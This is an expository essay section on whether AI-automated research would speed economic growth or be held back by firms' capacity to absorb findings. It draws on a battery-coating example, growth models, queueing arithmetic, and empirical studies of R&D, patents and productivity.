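# Automated research and the capacity to absorb its results

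## From research finding to economic growth

Automated research is research in which AI systems do most of the work that scientists and engineers used to do, such as reading the literature, forming hypotheses, designing experiments and interpreting the results. According to an old idea in growth theory, living standards rise over the long run because people find better ways of making things. If AI systems find them faster, growth should speed up. But a finding doesn't raise output until an organisation notices it, checks it, adapts it to existing practices and puts it into use.

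Absorption covers every step from a finding to its productive use. It may turn out to be the bottleneck, the stage that limits the whole process however fast the other stages become. Automating research could remove that limit, shift it to another stage, or leave it where it was. Forecasts of growth under AI differ a good deal depending on which of these outcomes the forecasters assume.

### The path of a battery coating

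Suppose a research group finds a very thin coating that slows the wear of the positive electrode in a lithium-ion battery. People in the industry have described in some detail the route such a coating would take.

A university or public laboratory would probably make the discovery. Frith, Lacey and Ulissi (2023), in *A non-academic perspective on the future of lithium-based batteries*, place academic work at levels 1 to 4 of a readiness scale whose top levels, 9 and 10, mean cars in mass production. They roughly estimate that a project at the two lowest levels costs $10,000 to $100,000. The evidence would come from a coin cell that stores at most 10 milliamp-hours of charge, while a single cell in Volkswagen's ID.3 electric car stores 78 amp-hours, nearly 8,000 times as much. Laboratory cells also tend to contain far more lithium and electrolyte than would be practical in a commercial cell,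 which can hide how quickly a material would wear out.

Once a researcher at a company that makes battery cells notices the result, the company's research staff do most of the checking. They repeat the experiment, then try the coating under conditions closer to those in a car. Many results fail at this stage. Frith and colleagues recount that General Motors was close to investing in the start-up Envia when it failed to reproduce Envia's results. Dyson, the appliance maker, bought the battery start-up Sakti3 for $90 million in 2015 and wrote off the investment three years later. The industry calls passing all the checks qualification. The Volta Foundation's *Defining Materials Qualification Pathways in the Battery Industry* (2026) defines qualification as a material's demonstrated readiness for commercial use, in a particular cell or product, to deliver a particular benefit, so a coating that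 qualifies for one cell does not automatically qualify for another.

Integrating the coating into a product involves more firms. A materials supplier has to learn to make it in bulk, and Goodwin (2026), chief technologist at the British innovation centre CPI, calls the move from grams to pilot batches of several kilograms a critical bottleneck. For an earlier battery material, researchers at the US government's Argonne National Laboratory had to find the right temperature, starting chemicals, reaction times and environment, all at a low enough cost. Meanwhile, the cell maker and a carmaker work through a series of prototypes. The first, the A-sample, fixes the cell's size and shape, and the B-sample fixes its design. In *The A-Sample*, the battery company SES AI puts the cost of the joint work on the A-sample at $50 million to $100 million.

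Manufacturing engineers, suppliers and the carmaker's quality staff handle deployment. The C-sample is made on a production line, and the D-sample is made on that line at full scale. Testing grows from hundreds of cells for the A-sample to tens of thousands for the C-sample, and the carmaker expects fewer than ten defective cells in a million. SES AI allows one to two years for the B-sample and another one to two for the C- and D-samples together. If the product needs a new plant, building it takes several years. Frith and colleagues estimate that reaching vehicle production typically requires an investment of $1 billion to $10 billion.

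Finally, the new technology spreads to other firms through licences, imitation and purchased components. According to Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne Battery Technology Helps Power Chevy Volt* (2016), an intensive, publicly funded study of lithium-ion batteries in the late 1990s produced a patented electrode material. The Korean manufacturer LG Chem licensed it in 2011 and used it in the battery of General Motors' Chevrolet Volt. The Department of Energy's *Battery Cathode Developed by Argonne Powers Plug-in Electric Vehicles* lists four more licensees, including Envia, and reports that the material also went into Ford's electric Focus and that LG Chem improved on it for the next Volt. More than a decade passed between the research and the car, but the dates do not show how much of that time was spent working and how much waiting.

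On these figures, discovery is by far the cheapest step. The comparison needs some care, because a battery plant serves many findings at once and a coating that suited existing production lines would need only a fraction of the money. Car batteries are also a demanding case. A software company can test and ship an improvement to its own code far more quickly, so the proportions will vary by field even where the steps are the same.

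Firms also differ in how well they take these steps. An organisation's absorptive capacity is its ability to recognise, assimilate and apply knowledge, usually from outside. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) traced this ability largely to what the firm already knows.

### Productivity and the production of ideas

Economists look for the effect of all this in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of combined labour and capital. (Some industry measures also count energy, materials and services among the inputs.) The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Office of Productivity and Technology*, calculates it as a remainder:

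TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share of costs × growth of capital) − (labour's share × growth of labour)

If output grows by 3%, capital by 3% and labour by 1%, and capital accounts for 40% of costs, then TFP has grown by 3 − 1.2 − 0.6 = 1.2%. This remainder reflects better management, larger scale and the movement of resources to more productive uses as well as technology, so a year of rising TFP is weak evidence about research.

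The coating raises TFP when a factory gets more or better batteries out of the same workers and machines. Until then it is part of frontier technology (the best methods known) but not yet part of technology in use (the methods firms work with). Adopting it may even lower productivity at first because, as Frith and colleagues point out, new manufacturing processes tend to reduce yields and raise capital spending when a plant introduces them.

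Growth theory approaches the matter from the other end. An ideas production function is an equation that turns research inputs into a rate of technological progress. In Paul Romer's version of 1990, which the think tank Economic Innovation Group explains for general readers in *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, the growth rate of ideas equals the number of researchers multiplied by their efficiency. Later models allow ideas to get harder to find. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a common form:

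Ȧ = L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, Ȧ is how much it improves per year, and L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ is the percentage by which progress rises when research labour rises by 1%. The exponent β measures how quickly research gets harder as technology advances.

Full automation changes the equation because better technology then increases the supply of researchers. If the effective quantity of research labour grows in proportion to A, the growth rate Ȧ/A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r. As technology improves, the growth rate rises if r is above 1 and falls if r is below 1. Much of the argument over explosive growth depends on the value of r. Explosive growth means either growth about ten times faster than today's (30% a year for an economy now growing at 3%) or growth whose rate keeps rising.

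Economists use the same symbol, A, for the technology that researchers produce and the technology that shows up in TFP. This treats an idea as being used in the economy as soon as someone has it. That simplification may be harmless when research and absorption move at a steady pace relative to each other, but it is much less clearly harmless when one of them becomes ten times faster. Some formal models of absorption therefore use separate symbols for frontier technology and technology in use.

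The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is zero, it can't make up for it at all, so a factory with spare positive electrodes but no negative ones makes no batteries. Above 1, a firm can in principle do without a task if it does enough of the others. Below 1, every task is essential, and putting more effort into the others brings less and less. Jones and Tonetti, two growth economists who study automation, call the case below 1 "weak links". Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) illustrates it with computers that invert matrices at enormous speed while people still decide which matrix to invert. Some papers use a parameter θ instead, with σ = 1/(1−θ), so a θ of −1 corresponds to a σ of one half.

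Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, builds an ideas production function out of such tasks. The automation share is the fraction of these tasks that machines perform. It can be much smaller than the fraction they could perform, since slow diffusion or regulation may keep people in jobs that AI could take over, as Cunningham and colleagues note. What counts as a research task is also unsettled. Jones lets the outcome be as narrow as the structure of one protein or as broad as the productivity of the whole economy, and he counts prototyping and testing among the possible tasks. On the broad reading, the function already includes much of absorption. A forecast that AI will do "90% of research" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the other 10% includes work such as testing in a pilot plant.

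### Delay and throughput

A step can hold up findings in two ways: each finding may take a long time to pass through it (delay), or the step may limit how many can pass per year (throughput). A step with a long delay can still have ample throughput. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) gives the example of a wine cellar, which may keep every bottle for ten years and still release as many bottles a year as it takes in.

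Suppose a firm receives 100 usable findings a year and can absorb 60, so its backlog grows by 40 a year. If research becomes ten times faster and the firm's capacity stays at 60, 1,000 findings arrive each year and the backlog grows by 940. After five years, a firm that began with no backlog has 4,700 findings waiting instead of 200. At that point, it would take about 78 years to reach the last finding in the queue, instead of a little over three. The firm's productivity grows no faster than before, because it still puts only 60 findings a year into use.

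Suppose instead that the firm can absorb any number of findings at once, but each takes ten years to put into use. The thousand findings from the first year of fast research all reach use ten years later, and the thousand from the second year follow a year after that, so the delay only postpones the gain.

The two firms are hard to tell apart for some time. In the slow firm with ample throughput, 1,000 findings a year go in and only 100, left over from earlier years, come out. Its stock of unfinished findings therefore grows by 900 a year, close to the 940 in the firm with the ceiling. After ten years, the slow firm's stock levels off at 10,000. This follows from Little's law, L = λW, where L is the average number of items in a system, λ is their arrival rate (unrelated to the exponent above), and W is the average time each item spends there. In the firm with the ceiling, both the stock and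 the wait keep growing. A large stock of unused findings is therefore poor evidence of a ceiling by itself. It is more useful to check whether waits are lengthening and whether the number of findings in use has begun to rise.

Reducing delay often raises throughput too. A laboratory with 300 test stations and a six-month test can check 600 coatings a year. With a one-month test, results would arrive sooner and the same stations could check 3,600. Battery researchers are working on shorter tests, and *An Accelerated Testing and Analysis Framework for Qualification of Battery Materials* (2026) presents early go/no-go decisions that do not require long-term charging and discharging. Building more stations would also raise throughput, but each test would still take six months.

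The example treats all findings as equally valuable, but some are worth more than others. A firm that can absorb only 60 findings would gain more from the best 60 of 1,000 than from the best 60 of 100. How much more depends on how well it can judge findings before paying to check them. Firms also do not usually keep a list of the findings they have failed to use. Most of the 940 would be papers nobody opened and projects nobody funded, so a real backlog may be visible only as a fall in the share of findings that anyone uses.

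### Three possible verdicts

If automation removes the limit, the use of findings grows in proportion to the number produced, after whatever delay the steps add. Our firm would put all of its thousand findings a year into practice, and waits would not get longer at any step.

If the limit has moved, the old queue shrinks and a new one grows at a different step. For example, AI might check all 1,000 coatings as they arrive, but the pilot plant can take only 150 a year. The firm would then use 150 coatings a year instead of 60, and another 850 checked coatings would pile up each year waiting for the plant. The gain depends entirely on the capacity of the next-slowest step, so it could be large or very small, and the firm would be hardly better off if the plant could take only 61 coatings a year.

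If the limit has not changed, use stays at 60 and the existing queue grows. Faster research then adds to frontier technology but adds almost nothing to technology in use, except what the firm gains by choosing better.

This section starts with the record of firms and past growth, which shows how tight the limit on absorbing research results was before AI. It then uses growth models to show how much such a limit would matter. The rest covers the backlogs already forming where AI has sped up discovery, and whether AI can do the work at the steps where they form.

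## Measuring how well firms absorb outside research

Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, argued that a firm's research and development (R&D) both produces new information and teaches the firm to use what competitors, universities and government laboratories discover. Economists had previously assumed that any firm could use a published finding at no cost. On that assumption, R&D yields only new information, and a firm has less reason to fund it the more the results leak to rivals. If Cohen and Levinthal are right, absorbing outside research costs money, and much of that money has come from firms' research budgets. This makes it harder to compare how fast an economy makes discoveries with how fast it can use them, because the same people have been doing much of both.

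### Why prior knowledge matters

In their 1990 paper, Cohen and Levinthal start with how individuals learn. People remember new information by linking it to concepts they already have, so they learn more easily in subjects they know well. For example, students who knew the programming language Pascal learned a second language, LISP, much more effectively than students who began with LISP. Brief exposure isn't enough, because this kind of knowledge takes practice. Firms therefore learn most easily in areas close to what they already do, and their expertise shifts slowly. Some breadth also helps, since nobody can be sure which field the next useful finding will come from.

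A firm's absorptive capacity is more than the sum of what its employees know. The chemist who reads about a new battery coating usually isn't the engineer who would have to run it through a production line. Many firms rely on gatekeepers, people who follow outside research and explain it to their colleagues, but this only works if the colleagues know enough to understand the explanation. Cohen and Levinthal also think firms shouldn't rely on a single gatekeeper when technology is changing quickly and unpredictably, because it isn't clear where in the firm a given finding would be useful. They would rather expose many people to outside research. A shared specialised language makes it easy for colleagues to talk to each other, but they may lose touch with everyone else.

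They think a firm can buy the capacity to absorb outside research only to a limited extent, whether by hiring experts or taking over another company. Much of the relevant knowledge concerns the firm's own routines, equipment and problems, and people learn it by working there. They cite research by Lee and Allen, who found considerable delays before new technical staff became integrated, particularly in product and process development. For example, a coatings specialist hired by a cell maker will still need time to learn how its plant works.

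Because new knowledge builds on old, a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never get back in. Cohen and Levinthal call this lockout. The firm can't judge early signs that the field is becoming important, so it sees no reason to invest, and by the time the importance is obvious, catching up costs more. When calculators changed from electromechanical to electronic, several manufacturers left the industry.

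They claim that the faster a field produces knowledge, the larger the staff a firm needs to keep up with it. They were writing about human staff, but the claim bears directly on automated research.

### Survey evidence from American manufacturers

Cohen and Levinthal had no direct measure of absorption, so they tested a prediction instead. If firms do research partly to learn from others, the abundance of outside knowledge should have a stronger effect on how much research they do when that knowledge is hard to learn. A firm can use an equipment supplier's advice without much research of its own, but it needs to do more to use a result from a university physics department, because the physicists weren't trying to solve the firm's problem.

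The information on industries came from an earlier survey of R&D managers. The managers had rated, on a seven-point scale, the relevance of eleven scientific fields to technical progress in their line of business and the importance of outside sources such as universities and suppliers. Figures on R&D spending for 1975 to 1977 came from the US Federal Trade Commission. The full sample had 1,719 business units from 318 firms in 151 lines of business.

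The results mostly fitted the prediction. In one of the three estimation methods, an extra point of relevance for a basic science was associated with R&D spending higher by 0.189% of sales, while an extra point for an applied science was associated with spending lower by 0.080% of sales. The difference between basic and applied science was statistically significant under all three methods. Outside sources also ranked as expected, with knowledge from universities having the largest association with R&D, followed by government laboratories, materials suppliers and equipment suppliers, although not every step in that ranking was statistically reliable.

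Computer science was an exception among the applied fields, because its association with R&D was about as strong as that of some basic sciences. Cohen and Levinthal suggest that computer science was advancing so fast that firms needed more research just to assimilate it. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and it covers only one field, so it is weak evidence. Still, the computer science result is the closest their data come to showing what firms do when outside findings arrive faster.

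Cohen and Levinthal also examined whether leaks of knowledge between competitors, which economists call spillovers, discourage research. In chemicals and electrical equipment, two of the four industry groups large enough to analyse separately, R&D was higher where spillovers were greater. The estimates fell just short of statistical significance under one method, and Cohen and Levinthal don't regard them as a direct test of their model. But the pattern makes sense if a firm has to do research to benefit from its competitors' spillovers.

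In *The Need For Absorptive Capacity Alleviates the Free-Rider Problem in Knowledge Production*, Denrell, Luukkonen and colleagues model the incentives as a game in which each person divides their time between producing knowledge and learning from others. Suppose that full-time production yields a payoff of 1, and that full-time learning would yield 4 if everybody else only produced. When anyone can learn without preparation, people spend only a quarter of their time producing, and each ends up with a payoff of 1, the same as if learning from others were impossible. If the ability to learn instead rises in proportion to the time a person spends producing, their formulas imply that people spend 68% of their time producing and get a payoff of about 1.27. The difficulty of absorption makes everyone better off because it stops people from living entirely off others' work. This is a theoretical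 result, and real firms have other reasons to do research, such as patents, but it is a reason not to treat all the effort of absorbing research as waste.

The survey evidence concerns spending, and it suggests that firms behave as if learning were one reason to do research. Finding out whether the spending helped them absorb outside research requires looking at productivity.

### Productivity in twelve countries

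During the Second World War, Britain gave the United States its plans for the jet engine, and the Americans needed ten months to redraw them to suit American practice. Griffith, Redding and Van Reenen (2000), in *Mapping the Two Faces of R&D*, use this example, which they owe to the economist Kenneth Arrow, to introduce a statistical study of how countries catch up. Their data cover thirteen manufacturing industries in twelve rich countries from 1970 to 1992. For each industry and year, they define the frontier as the country with the highest TFP. They then estimate an equation for TFP growth in the other countries:

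Δln A = β Δln A_F − δ₁ ln(A/A_F) − δ₂ (R/Y) ln(A/A_F) + ρ (R/Y) + fixed effects + error

Here A is the industry's TFP in a given country and A_F is its TFP in the leading country. R/Y is R&D spending as a share of the industry's value added. Both R/Y and the gap, ln(A/A_F), are the previous year's. The gap is negative for a country that is behind, so the minus signs turn a larger gap into faster growth. (The β here is unrelated to the exponent in the ideas production function.)

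The coefficient ρ measures how much R&D adds to growth in a country with no gap to close, which Griffith and colleagues interpret as innovation. The coefficient δ₁ measures catch-up that happens whatever the country spends on R&D. The coefficient δ₂, on the interaction between R&D and the gap, matters most for absorption. It measures whether an extra dollar of R&D does more for growth when there is more to copy. The fixed effects remove permanent differences between industries and countries, such as German chemicals always having been a strong industry, as well as shocks common to all of them in a given year.

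In their preferred version, which uses 1,822 observations from 1974 to 1990, β is 0.122, δ₁ is 0.068, δ₂ is 1.022 and ρ is 0.418. In an industry with half the leader's TFP, where ln(A/A_F) is about −0.69, raising R&D by one percentage point of value added would add 0.42 percentage points to annual TFP growth through innovation and another 0.71 through catch-up. In the leading country, it would add only the 0.42 points from innovation.

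Griffith and colleagues then add education, measured by the share of the population with higher schooling. This lowers δ₂ to 0.838 and barely changes ρ, which is now 0.412. The table applies these estimates to manufacturing as a whole. The last two columns show the percentage points of annual TFP growth associated with one more percentage point of value added spent on R&D.

| Country | Average TFP relative to the leader, 1974–90 | Total effect of R&D | Part due to catch-up |
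|---|---:|---:|---:|
| United States | 99% | 0.417 | 0.005 |
| Germany | 90% | 0.499 | 0.087 |
| Japan | 70% | 0.708 | 0.296 |
| United Kingdom | 63% | 0.805 | 0.393 |
| Finland | 52% | 0.952 | 0.540 |

In Finland, more than half of the estimated benefit of R&D came from catching up. Education similarly had a larger effect in countries further behind. When the equation includes education, δ₁, the effect of being behind on its own, drops to 0.023, too small to distinguish from zero. Being behind therefore did not reliably speed up growth in countries without the researchers or the schooling to take advantage of it. Imports from the leading country had only a weak effect on catch-up.

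The standard error of δ₂ is 0.344, so the data are compatible with values from about 0.35 to 1.7, but the sign is stable. When Griffith and colleagues corrected TFP for differences in skills, working hours, profit margins, capacity use and prices, δ₂ stayed between about 0.65 and 1.1. When they let the effect of R&D vary across 113 country-industry pairs, the median effect was 2.42 far from the frontier and 0.168 close to it. They drew the same conclusion in the journal version, *Mapping the two faces of R&D* (2004), and added that US studies may underestimate the return to R&D because they leave out absorption.

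Other mechanisms could produce the same pattern. Countries near the frontier tended to spend more on R&D, and if firms start with their best projects, the first dollars of a small research budget will earn more than the last dollars of a large one. R&D would then look more productive in lagging countries even if nobody there copied anything. Griffith and colleagues also use the previous year's R&D and assume that it doesn't respond to this year's shocks, but a firm that expects a good year may raise its research budget in advance. They tested for a sign of this, correlation between one year's errors and the next, and found none, which is reassuring but much weaker evidence than an experiment would provide.

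### Leaders, Absorbers and Followers

Country averages hide large differences between firms. In *The Rise of Absorptive Research in Corporate America*, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2025) studied American corporate research between 1945 and 1980. They used several indicators of each firm's research activity to sort the firms with ensemble learning, which combines the results of several statistical models.

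A small fraction of firms were classified as Leaders, which did research at the scientific frontier in the hope of making breakthrough inventions. Absorbers also invested in research, but mainly to take in outside discoveries and use them in their own inventions. Followers typically made incremental improvements based on older science. Leaders were more likely to be at the technological frontier, had more market power and benefited from government contracts.

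For Absorbers, the main role of R&D was the second one, keeping up with other people's research. The corporate laboratories of that period look like a great research effort in the spending figures, but some of that money went toward keeping up with outside work. Sorting firms this way means inferring their purpose from outward signs, and many laboratories must have had both purposes.

According to Arora and colleagues, firms had less need for laboratories to absorb outside research once universities and start-ups began to commercialise academic discoveries themselves. Part of the work of absorption moved to other organisations. This is compatible with Cohen and Levinthal's doubts about buying absorptive capacity, because a firm can instead buy the finding in a more finished form, which takes less capacity to use. They expected an innovation to spread faster when it comes fully built into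 a machine than when its users need expertise of their own. A cell maker that buys coated powder from a supplier needs to know less about coatings than one that starts from a journal article, though it still has to qualify the powder for its own cells.

### The trouble with R&D as a measure

The idea of absorptive capacity spread much faster than any agreed way of measuring it. *Microfoundations of Internal and External Absorptive Capacity Routines* reports that over 10,000 papers, chapters and books cited the idea in its first twenty years, and that interpretations of it vary across areas of organisational research.

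Researchers usually measure a firm's capacity to absorb outside research by its R&D spending, but this is a poor proxy. The same budget pays for inventing and for learning, so a researcher who finds that high-R&D firms do well can't easily tell whether inventing or learning helped them. R&D spending also misses much of absorption. Cohen and Levinthal point out that firms gain absorptive capacity from manufacturing experience and from sending staff for technical training. Later steps, such as refitting a plant or retraining its operators, may appear in the accounts as investment or ordinary running costs. A firm could have an excellent research department and still be slow to put anything into production.

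Researchers can ask about absorption more directly in surveys, but a manager who thinks the firm is doing well will probably rate it highly at both learning and innovating. The two ratings will then be correlated whether or not one causes the other. Cohen and Levinthal largely avoided this problem by taking the ratings from one source and the spending from another. However, their ratings describe whole industries, so they can't show which firms within an industry were better at learning.

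Another problem with applying the old estimates to automated research is that they come from a period when employees learned by doing research. If machines do the research, the link between a firm's R&D budget and what its employees know could weaken, and δ₂ might be a poor guide to what the firm gets for its money.

### From firms to national growth

The evidence indicates fairly clearly that firms need relevant knowledge of their own before they can use outside findings, and that this knowledge is costly, takes time to build and doesn't transfer easily from one field to another. It doesn't establish that what a country's firms can absorb sets an upper limit on its growth.

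A country can replace firms that fail to absorb new research. The calculator makers that could not manage electronics left the market, and people kept buying calculators. Firms also invest in absorptive capacity, and Cohen and Levinthal's model implies that they invest more when there is more to learn, so a large increase in useful findings would give many of them a reason to expand it. However, *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth* (Aghion and Jaravel, 2015) notes that where absorptive capacity is very low, more outside knowledge may not increase the incentive to build it, so the firms and countries with the most to gain could fail to respond.

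Slow absorption may also affect the level of productivity without affecting its long-run growth. Aghion and Jaravel use a simple equation to show how:

growth = own innovation + m × (leader's productivity ÷ own productivity − 1)

The term m is the intensity of imitation, or how much of the gap the country closes in a year. Suppose the leader grows at 2% a year and a follower's own innovation contributes 1%. The follower settles at 83% of the leader's productivity if m is 5%, and at 71% if m is 2.5%. In both cases it ends up growing at 2%, because the gap widens until imitation adds the other percentage point. Griffith and colleagues derive the same property from their own equation.

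If the leader's growth rises to 20% while m stays at 5% and the follower's own innovation stays at 1%, the follower drops to about 21% of the leader's productivity. Eventually it too grows at 20%, even though it is no better at absorbing technology than before. This result depends on the assumption that absorption takes time but has no limit on throughput, so that a country about a fifth as productive as the leader can still close 5% of the gap every year, however much new technology that involves.

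Aghion and Jaravel also discuss models without that convenient assumption. In one by Howitt and Mayer-Foulkes, the further behind a country is, the more skilled workers it needs to catch up, so m can fall as the gap widens, and some countries stagnate while others converge. We can't tell from the 1970s and 1980s data which assumption would hold if research were much faster, because no country in the sample averaged less than about half of the leader's productivity in total manufacturing over the whole period.

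These data are also of little use for studying the leader itself. Griffith and colleagues define the frontier as the most productive country, so it represents the best technology already in use somewhere. A finding that no country has used doesn't widen the measured gap. The American figure of 0.417 for the effect of R&D consists almost entirely of what they call innovation. But American firms were also absorbing discoveries from universities and from one another, and the equation counts any resulting productivity gain as innovation. It therefore can't show whether growth at the frontier was limited by a shortage of new ideas or of firms able to use them.

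## Checking whether past growth lacked ideas or their use

American research effort rose about 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, yet productivity grew no faster at the end of that period than at the start. One explanation is that ideas have become harder to find, so each researcher adds less to growth. Another is that researchers find as much as before, but the economy has become worse at turning their findings into output. AI researchers would supply the ideas that growth has lacked if the first explanation is right, but if the second is right, they would add to findings that firms already fail to use.

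### Dividing growth by research effort

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, made the best-known case for scarce ideas. They rearrange Romer's equation to infer how productive researchers have been:

research productivity = productivity growth ÷ research effort

Research effort is R&D spending divided by the wage of highly educated workers, which is roughly the number of researchers the money could hire.

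Their main example is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. That is steady growth of about 35% a year. In the 2017 working paper, they added up the relevant research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers and found that effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. If effort in 1971 equals 1, research productivity (growth divided by effort) fell from 35 to 35 ÷ 18 = 1.9, or by 6.8% a year. The increase in effort ranges from 8-fold to 26-fold depending on how much of the industry's research counts as work on Moore's Law.

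For the whole US economy, research productivity (TFP growth divided by research effort) has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s. Most of this fall comes from rising effort, since TFP growth fell by less than half. Research productivity also fell for corn, soybeans and wheat, though one of two measures for cotton rose. It fell for new drugs too, and for more than 85% of the publicly traded firms in the sample.

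Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises productivity by a constant percentage, so a discovery that nobody uses doesn't count. This makes it hard to tell a shortage of ideas from a failure to use them. They acknowledge that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" An essay in the magazine Asterisk gives the example of better seeds that farmers don't buy because they haven't heard of them or consider them risky. Crop yields would stagnate and research productivity would appear to fall, even though the plant breeders had done their job.

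Suppose 100 researchers once produced ideas worth 2% growth a year, and firms used all the ideas. Now 400 researchers produce ideas worth 8%, but firms use only a quarter of them. Growth is still 2%, so measured research productivity has fallen by three quarters. It would have fallen just as much if firms still used every idea but each researcher had become a quarter as productive.

This objection is much stronger for TFP and crop yields than for transistor counts. TFP depends on what every firm in the economy does, and crop yields depend on what farmers plant, so slow adoption could hold both down. Transistor counts describe chips that manufacturers have already learned to make, so slow adoption by customers can't explain the factor of 18. Difficulty putting laboratory designs into production could explain part of it, but chip makers' research budgets pay for much of that work. So at least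 in semiconductors, steady progress did take far more research than before.

### Following ideas from research to sales

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) measured the link from research to patents separately from the link from patents to growth. It matched US patents to Census Bureau records covering almost all private employers outside farming to build a panel from 1977 to 2021. Because the patent office takes years to grant a patent, the study counted applications only up to 2016.

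To allow for differences in quality, they also counted "breakthrough" patents and citations from other firms' patents. A breakthrough patent ranks in the top 5% of all patents since 1836 for having wording that differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Both measures stop in 2011 because they depend on later patents.

Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose to about one and a half times their initial level, and citations per dollar also rose. Breakthroughs per dollar surged with the personal computer and the internet, then fell, but ended higher than they began. Publicly traded firms, which many earlier studies relied on, had fewer patents per dollar at the end than at the beginning. But their share of patents fell from 63% to 55%, and manufacturers' share fell from over 70% to 30%, so a sample of large listed manufacturers misses a growing part of American invention.

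The average number of patents per dollar of R&D can rise even while an additional dollar yields fewer patents than before, so Fort and colleagues estimated how a firm's patents changed when its own R&D changed. A firm that raised its R&D by 10% typically obtained about 2.5% more patents in the late 1970s and about 4.6% more by 2012–16.

One result fits the scarce-ideas explanation better. After allowing for each firm's R&D spending, the average number of patents per firm declined over the period. Only two of 18 versions of the estimate showed a significant decline of this kind, and neither used citations or breakthroughs. But one of the two used the most conventional measures, patents granted and R&D spending, so it deserves more weight than a simple count suggests.

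In 1977–82, firms whose patent stock grew by an extra 10 percentage points had, on average, an extra 1.2 points of growth in sales per worker, after allowing for firm size and age. In 2012–17, the same difference in patent growth went with an extra 3.7 points.

If inventing firms had become worse at using their own ideas, this link should have weakened. It didn't, which is fairly good evidence that they hadn't. It is much weaker evidence about absorption in general, because the link begins with a firm's own patent and so leaves out any outside findings that the firm overlooked or lacked the knowledge to use. A steady link also doesn't show that firms used their inventions well, since the estimates would look the same if firms had wasted half of them in both 1980 and 2015. And a patent can raise its owner's sales without raising national output, by keeping a competitor out of the market.

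Patents are also a poor measure of ideas. Firms keep many inventions secret, and Fort and colleagues acknowledge that unpatented ideas could matter more for growth and could be getting harder to find. They reply that a decline in patent quality should have weakened the link between patents and growth. That is a reasonable argument about patents, but it doesn't show what happened to unpatented ideas. The breakthrough measure may also be biased. It is based on wording, so it could favour a field whose vocabulary spreads quickly, and information firms held 37% of breakthroughs by the 2010s.

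According to Asterisk, an earlier version of the paper found that the average patent's stock market value had fallen. The essay treats this as a sign that markets reward good technology less than they used to, but the drop is equally consistent with the patented technology having become less valuable.

### The slowdown that patents leave unexplained

Fort and colleagues then split the sales growth of patenting firms into the part predicted by their patents, the part predicted by changes in employment, and the rest. The figures are percentages over each five-year period, and some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

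| Period | Total growth | Patents | Employment | Other factors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1977–82 | −5 | 1 | 9 | −15 |
| 1982–87 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 1987–92 | 27 | 2 | 6 | 19 |
| 1992–97 | 11 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 1997–2002 | 15 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 2002–07 | 10 | 3 | −1 | 8 |
| 2007–12 | −6 | 2 | −5 | −3 |
| 2012–17 | 6 | 2 | 5 | −1 |

Patents predict some growth in every period. Other factors contribute most in 1987–92, partly because the Census Bureau's data on finance begin in 1992, and their contribution turns negative after 2007. These factors are mostly shocks common to all firms, including the financial crisis, and the estimates can't separate one cause from another.

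The decline starts from a high point around 1990. In the estimates for sales per worker, the unexplained part of growth is close to its 1977–82 level by the end of the period. The decline can therefore help explain why growth slowed after the early 2000s, but not why growth failed to speed up over four decades of rising research.

The patents column is relevant to that longer puzzle. R&D roughly tripled, but the growth predicted from patents did not rise, because the prediction depends on the percentage growth of each firm's patent stock. A firm with 100 patents needs ten more to grow its stock by 10%, while a firm with 1,000 needs 100 more. Bloom and colleagues also define ideas in percentage terms, so part of the dispute is about units. Researchers could produce as many patents as ever while each patent adds a smaller percentage to existing knowledge. Fort and colleagues respond that the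 growth rate of the total US patent stock has risen, with large swings, even though there is no reason to expect the rate within individual firms to keep rising.

To explain the slowdown since the early 2000s, Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may now benefit less from one another's ideas. *What Happened to U.S. Business Dynamism?* (Akcigit and Ates, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion using a model fitted to US data. It compares several possible causes of declining competition and entry, and finds that the most important was slower spread of knowledge from leading firms to laggards. In a 2020 account of this research, Akcigit and Ates explain that leaders who face less pressure from rivals also have less reason to innovate. Poor diffusion would then also lead to a shortage of new ideas, and both explanations for weak growth would apply.

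Asterisk objects that "diffusion" in this model is only the chance that a laggard catches up. A laggard might not understand the leader's methods, or might understand them but lack the money or customers to use them. Only the first is a failure to learn, though both keep the technology in use below the frontier.

New methods also spread when the firms that have them grow while the others shrink. Suppose an industry has two firms, each with half the workers. Each worker produces 150 units at one firm and 100 at the other, so the average is 125. If the better firm expands until it employs 70% of the workers, the average rises to 135, even though neither firm has improved its methods.

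This process seems to have weakened. *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity* (Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2018) used Census data that included about 2 million annual observations of manufacturing plants. Productivity gaps between businesses in the same industry had widened, which should have moved more workers to the more productive ones, but hiring had come to depend less on productivity. Among young high-tech firms, the response of hiring to productivity after 2000 was about half of its 1990s peak in manufacturing, and two thirds of it across the whole economy. Decker and colleagues inferred that something was making it costlier for firms to expand or shrink, but did not observe those costs directly.

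They estimated that by 2010 the weaker response was reducing TFP growth in high-tech manufacturing by as much as two percentage points a year. They were more cautious about national productivity, and in the published version of 2020 they called the evidence for a drag on it suggestive. In *Declining Dynamism, Allocative Efficiency, and the Productivity Slowdown* (2017), they found that smaller gains from moving resources to better firms could account for the productivity slowdown between the late 1990s and the mid-2000s. Less movement of resources is not always a bad sign, however. American retailing became more productive as large chains, whose stores seldom close, replaced independent shops.

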